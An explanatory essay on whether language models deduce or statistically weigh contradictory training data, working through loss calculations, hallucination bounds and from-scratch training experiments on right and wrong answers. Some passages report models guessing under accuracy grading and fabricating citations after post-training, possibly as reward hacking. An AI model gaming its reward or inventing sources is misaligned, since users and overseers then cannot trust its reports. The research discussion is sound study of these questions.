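# Do language models reason by deduction or by statistical weighting of conflicting data?

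## The question and what each answer predicts

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next. Most current models are transformers, which are neural networks built from a stack of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at each position use the tokens before it. The network's output depends on its weights, often billions of adjustable numbers that start out random and are set during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run passages from a body of text, the corpus, through the network, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The training loss, cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.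 After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The trained model writes by repeatedly picking a token based on the probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the network again.

Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the model's own output scores on some task.

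False sentences count the same as true ones in the pretraining loss, and a large corpus contains many of both, often on the same point. Fiction, propaganda and superseded science are obvious sources of falsehoods, but careful reference works contain them too. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 single facts at random from the English Wikipedia. Their search system flagged 44 as possibly contradicted elsewhere in the encyclopedia, and they confirmed 23 by hand. That is 3.3%, plus or minus 1.7 points, and it is a lower bound because the system misses some conflicts. In a larger set of conflicts they collected, more than half were numerical, and many of those were off by one. In one case, an article says François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the dukedom of Châtellerault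 in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates the title 23 years earlier. Such conflicts arise because text goes out of date, editors do not know what other articles contain, and people make mistakes.

Suppose someone asks a model about a point on which its training data conflicts. On one account, the model resolves the conflict statistically, and its answer follows the weight of each claim in the data, which depends on how often the claim appears, in what kind of text, and how predictable it is. On the other account, training also produces rules of inference in the model, which it can apply to reach conclusions and reject claims that do not fit.

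### The statistical account

In *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette (2025) argues that a large corpus must be consistent for it to make sense to assume that a model trained on it knows whatever it contains. If the corpus contains both the claim that the Earth is round and the claim that it is flat, the model will give one answer or the other depending on the prompt. Restricting the corpus to textbooks would not help, because scientific theories coexist with rivals and later theories contradict earlier ones. Brette adds that the model would not sound unsure where its sources conflict, because "if you merge two confident propositions, you get a confident contradiction, not doubt." More text and a bigger model would not fix these problems.

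This argument seems right against the belief that sheer volume of text produces consistency, but it proves less about the model's answers than Brette wants. A language model estimates probabilities given a context, and flat-Earth claims cluster in texts that look different from astronomy books. A model that has learned which kind of text makes which claim keeps the two claims separate, and it may answer ordinary questions about the Earth's shape the same way every time. The argument is stronger for the dukedom of Châtellerault, where two pages in the same sober style give different years and nothing on the surface shows which is wrong. In a companion post, Brette goes further, saying that a good statistical model of inconsistent text will never produce consistent reasoning. This assumes that the best way to predict text is to store what it asserts, which defenders of the opposing account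 deny.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* by looking at what models output. They focus on abduction, the inference from an effect to a likely cause, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it probably rained. When asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened oil and then settle on the battery, much as a mechanic would. Floridi and colleagues argue that the model is sampling from associations learned from a corpus full of human explanations, which produces text with the form of an explanation without any abduction. They describe this as a stochastic core with an abductive appearance. As evidence, they cite invented medical syndromes and models that assert a statement in one context and its negation in another.

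Floridi and colleagues explain the tests on which models beat people by saying that the model has seen many similar examples in training. This explanation is hard to check, since almost any success can be attributed to some pattern in a corpus nobody has read through, and it is strained when no earlier text had solved the problem. But their position can be tested, because if the model has learned only the template of a problem, a change of format should break its performance.

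### The opposing account

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, put the other view briefly in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it: "it is statistics but what is statistics?" A longer version appears in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Its example is an online transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a new question and the professor thinks silently before answering. According to the page, a model cannot predict that answer accurately from memorised text, because the answer has never appeared before, so it has to reproduce what the silent thinking achieved.

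A model that predicted such answers perfectly would have to be able to do the physics, but real models predict imperfectly, and shortcuts can lower the loss considerably. The argument therefore shows that the training loss rewards reasoning where the text records reasoning, but experiments are needed to tell whether a given model learned to reason. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that current models are no longer pure predictors, since reinforcement learning rewards them for succeeding at tasks. This also weakens Brette's argument, which concerns only models of a corpus.

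*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that models learn procedures. It estimates how far each of 5 million pretraining documents raised or lowered the probability of two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger, but almost never for the mathematical questions. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers often showed a method, such as a formula or code for finding the slope of a line, and a document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with the others. This is roughly what one would expect if the models recall facts and apply procedures. However, the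 mathematics was easy, the generalisation stayed within one type of problem, and the study does not address conflicts between documents.

One training experiment bears on whether next-token prediction can teach a model anything rule-like. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a small transformer to predict the next line of formal proofs, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss and randomly renaming symbols to discourage reliance on particular letters. They then discarded the part of the network tied to the logical vocabulary and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. The model averaged 87.4% on 17 language tasks, compared with 77.3% for a model that had not been trained on the proofs, so something it learned from them was reusable with a different vocabulary. The tasks covered skills such as word forms and reading comprehension,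 so the result does not show that the model applies rules of logic to English sentences.

Part of the disagreement is about what "reasoning" means. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, hold that a system that imitates thinking aloud, tests its steps and corrects them is reasoning, though the result may be brittle. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) argues that, in language models, the term refers only to statistical inference under uncertainty. Neither definition is enough to predict what a model will do with two conflicting sentences.

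### Deduction, explosion and what to give up

Deduction is drawing a conclusion from premises by a rule that applies regardless of what the premises are about. Such an argument is valid, meaning that no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The best-known rule, modus ponens, lets us derive "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P", whatever P and Q stand for. Cheng and colleagues give the textbook definition of a derivation as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule to earlier formulas.

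A set of sentences is closed under implication if it contains everything that follows from its members. No one's actual beliefs meet this standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets a closed set as the sentences someone is committed to believing, whether or not the person has worked them out.

Closure goes badly wrong once a contradiction gets in. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence whatever, a principle known as explosion. *Qiana* (2026), a paper on a logic for representing beliefs, illustrates it with a proof that Elvis is alive. Applied to Brette's example, the proof takes four lines:

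1. The Earth is round.
2. The Earth is not round.
3. The Earth is round or Elvis is alive. (From line 1: an "or" sentence is true if either half is.)
4. Elvis is alive. (From lines 2 and 3: one half is false, so the other must hold.)

*Explosion and Reasoning* (Sgaravatti, 2025) uses the definition of validity to explain explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails every sentence. One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true while the second is false, and a contradiction cannot be true at all. Sensible people do not reason from contradictions to arbitrary conclusions. Gottlob Frege believed an axiom from which Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction, but this did not give Frege grounds to believe that the moon is made of cheese. Logicians have also built paraconsistent logics, in which explosion fails. In the contexts that *Qiana* uses to represent beliefs, Romeo can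 believe both that Juliet is dead and that she is alive without everything else following.

In classical logic, every sentence and its negation follow from an inconsistent corpus, so nobody can sensibly maintain that a model just deduces what follows from its corpus. A logic that blocks this explosion still leaves the problem of choosing which conflicting sentences to reject. For example, the premises "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" cannot all be true, but any two of them are consistent. The rules of inference provide no basis for dropping one rather than another.

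Philosophers call the study of that choice belief revision. The dominant model, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. One of its operations, contraction, removes a sentence and enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Another, revision, adds a new sentence while keeping the set consistent. Which old sentences are removed depends on a ranking that logic does not supply.

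Under Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. Suppose a dukedom dates from either 1515 or 1492, and both dates are equally likely at first. Three independent sources, each right 80% of the time, give 1515, and one source that is right 95% of the time gives 1492. The odds in favour of 1515 are then (0.8/0.2)³ ÷ (0.95/0.05) = 64/19, or about 3.4 to 1. If the three sources copied one another, they count as one source, and the odds become 4/19, or nearly 5 to 1 against 1515. Counting mentions gives 3 to 1 for 1515 in both cases.

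The two accounts are partly compatible. Even a perfectly logical reasoner would have to weigh sources to choose its premises, and a system could weigh first and deduce afterwards. Training may well produce both kinds of processing. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn to work step by step when the next token depends on only a little of the preceding text, and otherwise behave more like pattern recognisers. Under the strong statistical account, however, the model applies no rule after the weighing.

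### Four tests

| Test | If statistical weighting does all the work | If learned rules do the inferring |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to frequency | Answers follow how often, and in what kind of text, a claim or problem appears | Rare instances of a learned rule come out as well as common ones |
| Drawing of implications | Conclusions that no text states are missing or unreliable | Consequences of accepted premises come without separate training |
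| Indifference to wording and subject | Accuracy moves with phrasing and topic | The same logical form gets the same answer |
| Response to contradiction | The better-supported or better-cued claim wins, and its rival returns under another prompt | One premise goes, and the conclusions that rested on it go too |

Effects of frequency in the training data help decide between the two accounts only on some tasks. Anyone weighing evidence sensibly about a disputed date would consider the number of independent sources, so a frequency effect there does not distinguish the accounts. But the rules of addition are the same for common and rare numbers, so a frequency effect on addition counts against the rule account. Ruis and colleagues note that studies of brittle reasoning commonly find that performance depends on how often similar problems occur in the training data.

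One way to test whether a model can draw implications is to ask whether Aristotle owned a coffee machine, an example *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models* (2026) uses to illustrate the chaining of separately learned rules. Hardly any text discusses this, but people and recent models can answer it, presumably by combining when Aristotle lived with when coffee machines appeared. However, *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) cites the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", one of the simplest inferences. Passing a test of implications is weak evidence of deduction unless the experimenter can rule out that the conclusion was in the corpus.

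Wording and subject matter affect people as well. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave everyday problems to 142 people and 46 models. For example, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. People answered 58% of problems of this type correctly when they involved nearby objects and 64% when they involved distant places such as cities, although the geometry is identical. One model's pattern of difficulty across the categories correlated with the human pattern at 0.89. Stronger models made fewer errors than people did and resembled them less. If such lapses prove that a model never reasons, they prove the same about the participants. Studdiford and Lupyan also grant that machinery sensitive to content might produce behaviour that looks perfectly abstract, so behaviour alone doesn't establish the mechanism.

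Giving a model contradictory premises seems the most direct test, but it is easy to get wrong. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen models with downloadable weights chains of "if X then Y" rules over meaningless names. All seven models tuned to answer directly got every 128-step chain right. When an added premise denied a link in a five-step chain, the answer scored as correct was "Indeterminate", and those seven scored zero or very close to it. The other nine, trained to write out their reasoning, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. The near-zero scores are not clear evidence of pattern completion, because the correct answer to every unbroken chain was "True", and a model that always replied "True" would have scored nearly the same as those seven on both tasks. In classical logic, inconsistent premises also entail every conclusion, including the one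 queried. And, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the prompt never told the models to use "Indeterminate" for conflicts. A more precise test would check which premise the model gives up and whether it also gives up the conclusions that depended on that premise.

### Training, a single pass and written steps

People on both sides often conflate how training resolves conflicting data, what one pass through the network computes, and what a model achieves by writing out steps. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

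Training is always statistical. It sets a model's weights according to which continuations were more common in the corpus or which outputs earned more reward, even in a model that learns a flawless procedure for addition. This leaves open what the finished network does in a single pass, which might be closer to looking something up or to running an algorithm. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, called inferring one from the other a confusion of levels. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. The analogy fairly shows that statistical training is a bad reason to think the network only tallies word pairs, but it gives no evidence about what the network does instead. That requires examining the network's internals.

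Written steps change what a model can do because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass. In 2023 Sutskever told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to answer at once, but quite good at it when allowed to think out loud. Kempt and Lavie cite the underlying mathematical result that transformers that write intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than those that don't. Floridi and colleagues object that a hidden scratchpad is still token completion. That is true, but a derivation is valid if each line follows from earlier ones, and a reader, or for formal proofs a computer, can check this without knowing how the lines were produced.

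The check does not cover the premises. A model might recall the date of the dukedom in a single pass, taking whichever date carried more weight in its corpus, and then subtract the year of birth in writing. If it recalled 1515, it would correctly calculate that François became a duke at 23, but if it recalled the date from the faulty table, an equally correct subtraction would make him a duke in the year he was born.

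## What the training objective does with contradictory text

Because the pretraining loss ignores whether a sentence is true, what it does with a contradiction is a matter of calculation.

### The best prediction copies the proportions

Suppose 100 documents in a corpus give a person's date of birth. Seventy give date A, thirty give date B, and nothing earlier in the text hints at which is coming. Treat each date as a single token. If the model gives A the probability q and B the rest, its average loss over the 100 documents is

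L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Raising q helps on seventy documents and hurts on thirty. The two effects balance where the derivative is zero, at −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.611 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and moving away from 0.7 in either direction makes it worse:

| Probability given to A | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
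| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |
| 1.00 | infinite |

A model that assigned nearly all its probability to the majority date would perform far worse on the training objective than one that left some probability for other dates, because each of the thirty documents that give a different date would add a large loss.

The same holds for any number of rival claims. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the data, which the model cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses this to show that the ideal next-word predictor reproduces the true distribution of next words in every context. It adds that real models fall short because data, optimisation and the network's expressive power are limited.

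The 0.7 predicts how often documents will state A, though it is easy to misread as the probability that A is correct. It would still be 0.7 if sixty of the seventy documents that state A had copied it from one carelessly written page.

Real networks come close to this behaviour when the conflict is simple. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) describes four models fine-tuned on facts with two conflicting versions. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split just as evenly. On the same inputs, models trained without the conflict gave the first version 0.60 to 0.66. Across paraphrases of a question, GPT-2 XL produced both answers in 48% of cases, and the other three models did so in more than 65%.

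### A cue about the source can reverse the answer

Now suppose that 65 of the 100 documents read like an encyclopaedia and 35 like a forum. Sixty of the encyclopaedic texts say A, but only ten of the forum texts do. A model that can tell the two styles apart can minimise its loss in each separately:

| Kind of text | Say A | Say B | Best probability for A | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic (65) | 60 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.271 |
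| Forum (35) | 10 | 25 | 0.29 | 0.598 |
| All 100, using the cue | 70 | 30 | depends on the text | 0.386 |

Learning which kinds of writer say what lowers the average loss from 0.611 to 0.386 nats, so training pushes a model to learn it. The push would be just as strong if the forum were right and the encyclopaedia wrong.

The model's most likely date is now A in an encyclopaedic context and B in a forum. A model that gave the same date in both contexts would predict this corpus less accurately, so the training objective favours contradictory answers across contexts.

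A user's question belongs to neither group, so the model's answer depends on how much weight it gives to each group's pattern. If the encyclopaedic pattern has weight w and the forum pattern has weight 1 − w, the probability of A is 0.92w + 0.29(1 − w), which is above one half when w is above about 0.33. Asking the same question in a different tone would change the most likely answer if it moved w from 0.4 to 0.3.

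### Choosing the likeliest answer hides the conflict

The output also depends on how the software picks a token. If it samples from the model's probabilities, someone who asks the model without source cues ten times will get date B about three times. Many systems first sharpen the probabilities using a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales, which turns 0.7 into 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. If the software always picks the most likely token, the answer is always date A.

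A model that gives one date every time may have learned a split as close as 51/49, so its consistency is not evidence that the conflict was resolved. Accuracy scores can also hide a near-even split. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the most probable answer, so a predictor can be perfectly accurate while its probabilities are badly off.

The network can also exaggerate majorities, before any token is picked. Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, analyse transformers that recommend products or videos and show that attention can turn small differences in frequency into large differences in what the system displays. Their mathematics concerns recommenders, so it shows only that a trained transformer does not necessarily reproduce the proportions in its data.

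Picking the most likely answer sometimes favours the truth because errors are spread over many alternatives, which has little to do with reasoning. Suppose 40% of documents give the right date and the other 60% contain typing errors spread evenly over twelve wrong dates. Each wrong date then appears in only 5% of documents, so the right date is the most likely answer even though most documents are wrong. If the 60% all repeat the same mistake, that wrong date becomes the most likely answer.

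### Would a compact truth beat scattered errors?

Some researchers suspect that truth has a further advantage, because prediction is closely tied to compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an event to which the model assigns probability p, so lowering the cross-entropy shortens the encoded corpus. The minimum description length principle also includes the length of the model, so the best model M is the one that minimises L(M) + L(D|M), the bits needed to describe M plus the bits needed to encode the data D using M.

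*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) applies this to a corpus in which every problem appears with a right and a wrong answer. For 1,000 multiplications, say, the rules of multiplication encode all the right answers in a fixed number of bits. If each wrong answer is picked at random from sixteen possibilities, it takes 4 bits to specify, so all of them together take 4,000. A network with limited capacity might therefore learn the rules and not the errors. But suppose the wrong answers all come from one false rule, such as adding one to every product. Such a coherent error takes hardly more space to encode than the correct rules, so the argument gives no reason to expect the network to learn the right answers rather than the wrong ones.

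This idea cannot change the optimum derived above. If half the documents give a wrong answer, the best predictor assigns half its probability to wrong answers, however efficiently it stores the rules. Any advantage would have to come from how an imperfect network uses limited capacity and training time, so the idea is a hypothesis about real networks. Krestnikov keeps it only as a motivation, after two experiments designed to isolate the mechanism turned out to measure something else.

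### Falsehoods from a corpus without any

Even with clean data, a well-trained predictor would hallucinate, meaning it would generate plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for what they call arbitrary facts, which no one can work out from a rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A model is calibrated, in their sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability make up about that share of naturally occurring text.

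The proof idea goes as follows. Some facts in the world's text are missing from any corpus. An estimator due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives their share: the probability that the next fact drawn will be new is roughly the fraction of facts in the sample that have appeared exactly once. A calibrated model has to give new statements about this much probability in total. But it cannot tell which new statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so almost all of that probability lands on falsehoods. With n training documents, and with a probability of at least 99%, the simplest version of the bound is

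hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

For lunches, there are so many possible falsehoods that the third term is close to zero. A birthday has only 364 wrong dates, so the term is 0.82 and the bound is too weak to be useful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) fixes this weakness and extends the result to prompts and to answers of "I don't know". For birthdays, its bound subtracts 2/364 and a sampling term, which is about 0.005 for a billion examples. If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus of that size appear exactly once, a calibrated base model (one that has had only pretraining) should get at least about 19% of birthdays wrong.

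They derive this from a more general link between writing and judging. Take a test set in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as they occur in the source, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Use the language model as a judge by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − |V|/|E| − δ

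where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures miscalibration at that threshold. The judge can go wrong in two ways. It can accept an error, but then the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its weight in the test. Or it can reject valid statements because the model makes them too improbable. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the source does, and the few valid statements down there can absorb at most |V|/|E| of it. The rest goes to errors.

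Cross-entropy keeps δ small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, scaling their probabilities by one factor would lower the loss, and training would tend to find that improvement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* broadly supports this, finding that base models are remarkably well calibrated even on the meaning of whole answers. The size of the effect is less dependable. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the weights linking once-seen facts and miscalibration to hallucination vary considerably with the model and the data, and treats the relationship as qualitative.

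These theorems assume that the training data contains no errors, so they are easy to over-apply to contradictions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that the original framework counts any statement in the source as a "fact". By that definition, if the source contains two contradictory statements, a model that alternates between them never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues list errors in the data under "garbage in, garbage out" and expect them to raise error rates, but do not analyze them formally.

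A second assumption, which matters more for deduction, is that every statement missing from the corpus is equally likely to be true, in the form Das and Srivastava use. This rules out inference. If the corpus says that two sisters are twins and gives one sister's birthday, the other's birthday is much less uncertain than a stranger's, even if the corpus never states it. Under this assumption, Das and Srivastava show that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, and that more data alone does not fix this. Because the result applies only where there is nothing to infer from, it is not evidence that models cannot infer. Kalai and Vempala state that they see no statistical reason for hallucination on systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, where a model can learn the rule.

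### After pretraining

Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text badly. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi and Wei, 2026) supports this in a different framework. It studies algorithms that see examples from an unknown language and must keep producing valid strings of it. For any countable collection of languages, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. Harder collections form a hierarchy based on the error rate an algorithm needs. So endless falsehood results from matching the distribution of text on facts nobody can infer, which is a narrower task than producing true sentences.

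Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after further training because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never lowers the score. If the 0.7 for date A really were its chance of being right, answering A would score 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average with a one-point penalty for errors. With a three-point penalty, it would score 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

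A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on 4,326 factual questions with four models. In one condition, a model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so the more careful system looks worse under ordinary accuracy grading. But its score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 when grading deducted a point for each error.

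Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that better scoring may reduce guessing but cannot remove hallucination at its source, because a transformer only continues patterns and has no representation of what it does and does not know. They report that an external checker, which compares claims with a structured database and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails, prevented all false answers in their tests. This shows that a checker is sufficient where the database covers the question, but not that one is necessary. The four-model experiment also counts against their claim that a model has no basis for deciding when to abstain. When the prompt offered half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors, Grok 4's score under that penalty rose from 0.02 to 0.22 without outside help. Abstaining at random would have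 moved the score towards zero, so the model must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. All four models were still overconfident. With penalties of three or nine points, each would have scored higher by never answering.

The forum post *Paper close reading* objects that a chatbot can make a mistake when no fact is missing, and that it need not be uncertain about anything. When solving x² + 2x − 1 = 0, for example, it might correctly reach x + 1 = ±√2 and then write x = 1 ± √2. The inequality between writing and judging covers this mistake, since it applies to errors of every kind, but it implies only that a model that cannot tell valid lines from invalid ones will write invalid ones. It does not explain why a model fails at a particular step of algebra.

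Further training does not always reduce fabrication either. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations also raised fabrication sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the base ones. Rewarding answers that look well sourced could produce this, but so could training models to follow requests, including requests for sources. Naboulsi says the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

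### The objective does not fix the algorithm

The training objective specifies the probabilities a model should output, but not how the model computes them. A lookup table and a procedure for addition can give the same answers on every sum in a corpus, and so have the same loss, but only the procedure will get a new sum right. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Position* that two models can have almost the same test loss and still differ markedly in how they extend a rule to unfamiliar cases. Which of these models training produces depends on the architecture, the data and the path of optimisation. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers also changes the objective.

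Frequency can still interfere with correct inference. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ask whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer "walk", presumably because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there. In a larger test, eight model configurations chose between two similar scientists after reading a description that fitted only one. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, and many errors occurred even when the model could answer separate questions about the relevant facts.

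Hu and colleagues also offer a theorem in which the more frequent association determines the answer. Its key assumption is that, once part of a prompt has suggested two candidates, the rest does not change their relative odds. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Hu and colleagues accept that the error may disappear when the assumption fails. An ideal predictor would use the whole prompt, including the words "car wash", so these mistakes depart from the optimum and the training objective alone cannot explain them.

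The objective can reward deduction directly. Suppose each of the 100 documents gives the person's exact age on some dated occasion before it gives the date of birth, and the two always agree. A model that can subtract will predict every date almost perfectly, and its loss will fall from 0.386 nats to nearly zero. It will deduce A in seventy documents and B in thirty, each time correctly from what that document says, but the documents will still contradict each other.

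## Models trained from scratch on right and wrong answers

The easiest way to find out whether real networks favour the truth in a contradictory corpus is to train a model from scratch on one. The experimenter then knows everything in the training data, including how often each answer appeared and what form the errors took. Krestnikov did more than 500 such training runs for *Truth as a Compression Artifact* to test whether networks learn one compact set of true rules more easily than many unrelated errors.

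### Two kinds of wrong answer

The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematical problems in multi-step arithmetic, factorisation, equations and derivatives. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. In the correct solution, the bracket expands to 6x + 15 and the answer is 2x + 15.

In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. A program replaces one step with a plausible slip, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11, and the next problem gets a different slip. In another version, the errors are coherent, with one false rule for each type of problem. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the bracket always expands to 6x + 5, which makes the answer 2x + 5. A second corpus, which Krestnikov calls the standard one, includes each problem only once, with either a right or a wrong solution.

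The main models use the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, process text one character at a time and have 3.5 million to 86 million weights. Later runs use Qwen3, a newer design, with up to 3.08 billion weights. Most conditions use four models with different random starting weights.

### Why comparing pairs misleads

Pair accuracy, a common test for a preference, is the share of problems for which the model assigns a higher probability to the right solution than to one wrong solution. With random errors, the 86-million-weight models reached 87.4%, which looks like a strong preference for truth.

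But suppose half the solutions in the corpus are right, and the errors on a problem take four equally common forms. A model that merely copies the corpus frequencies gives the right solution a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. The right solution is then more probable than the wrong one in every pair, even though the wrong solutions together are as probable as the right one. With n equally common forms of error, the right solution has n/(n + 1) of the combined probability of any pair, or 0.8 when n is four.

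Krestnikov therefore uses the aggregate share, which compares the right solution with every wrong solution that the error program could have produced:

aggregate share = P(right) ÷ [P(right) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

In the example this is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. When half the solutions in the corpus are right, 0.5 is the null value, meaning the result for a model with no preference. A model that has memorised the particular wrong solution it saw also gets 0.5, because it gives that solution all of the remaining probability. A coherent rule produces only one wrong solution per problem, so in that case the two methods compare the same things and pair accuracy is fair.

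The aggregate share is also imperfect, because a model that has not learned the mathematics gives some probability to wrong answers even if its training data contained none. In a control without any false rule, the right answer's share should have been 100%, but it was 64.1% in the smallest models and 99.7% in those with 86 million weights. A share below 50% may therefore reflect poor arithmetic, and only a share above 50% is clear evidence of a preference.

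### A small preference, and none against a coherent rule

| Weights | Random errors, main corpus: pair accuracy | Random errors, main corpus: aggregate share | Random errors, standard corpus: aggregate share | Coherent errors, standard corpus: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
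| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

On the main corpus, the model with 86 million weights assigned 59.0% of the probability to the right solution. When the right solution was compared with only one wrong solution, its share was 77.6%. The two pairwise measures, 77.6% and 87.4%, therefore overstate the model's advantage over chance by a factor of three to four. At the same model size, the aggregate share was almost the same on the standard corpus, but results for smaller models differ between the two corpora.

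The nine points are a real departure from the best possible prediction, an even split. But if every problem were split 59 to 41, the loss would be only about 0.016 nats per solution higher than with an even split, so training does little to correct the departure.

The models showed no preference for correct solutions over solutions that followed the coherent false rules. In some early results they slightly preferred the false solutions, but those were about half a character shorter on average, and the preference mostly disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

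The type of error mattered more when the models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most likely next character. Among models with 86 million weights, those trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems and those trained with coherent errors solved 35.5%. On factorisation, they solved 70.4% and 38.3% respectively, and neither group solved any multi-step arithmetic problems. The difference need not reflect a preference for truth, because when errors are scattered across different wrong answers, the right answer can be the most likely one.

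### Frequency and contradictory rules

When the false rule is coherent and more common than the true one, the model follows the majority. Krestnikov varied the mix in the standard corpus for the smallest models:

| Right : wrong solutions in the corpus | Pairs in which the model preferred the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 53% |
| 40 : 60 | 72% |
| 30 : 70 | 85% |
| 20 : 80 | 90% |

At the 40:60 mix, a model that copied frequencies perfectly would give the false solution a probability of 0.6 and the true one 0.4 on every problem, and so prefer the false one in every pair. The model preferred it in only 72% of pairs, which suggests that a tiny model's probabilities vary from problem to problem around the proportions in the corpus. The other 28% do not show a tendency to favor correct solutions.

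Random errors do less damage than their frequency would predict, even when they outnumber correct solutions. With one, two or four random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied frequencies would assign the correct answer a probability of 50%, 33.3% or 20%. Models with 86 million parameters assigned it 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. The excess over copying did not shrink as errors became more frequent, though each figure comes from only two models. With four errors per correct solution, the models still assigned most of the probability to wrong answers.

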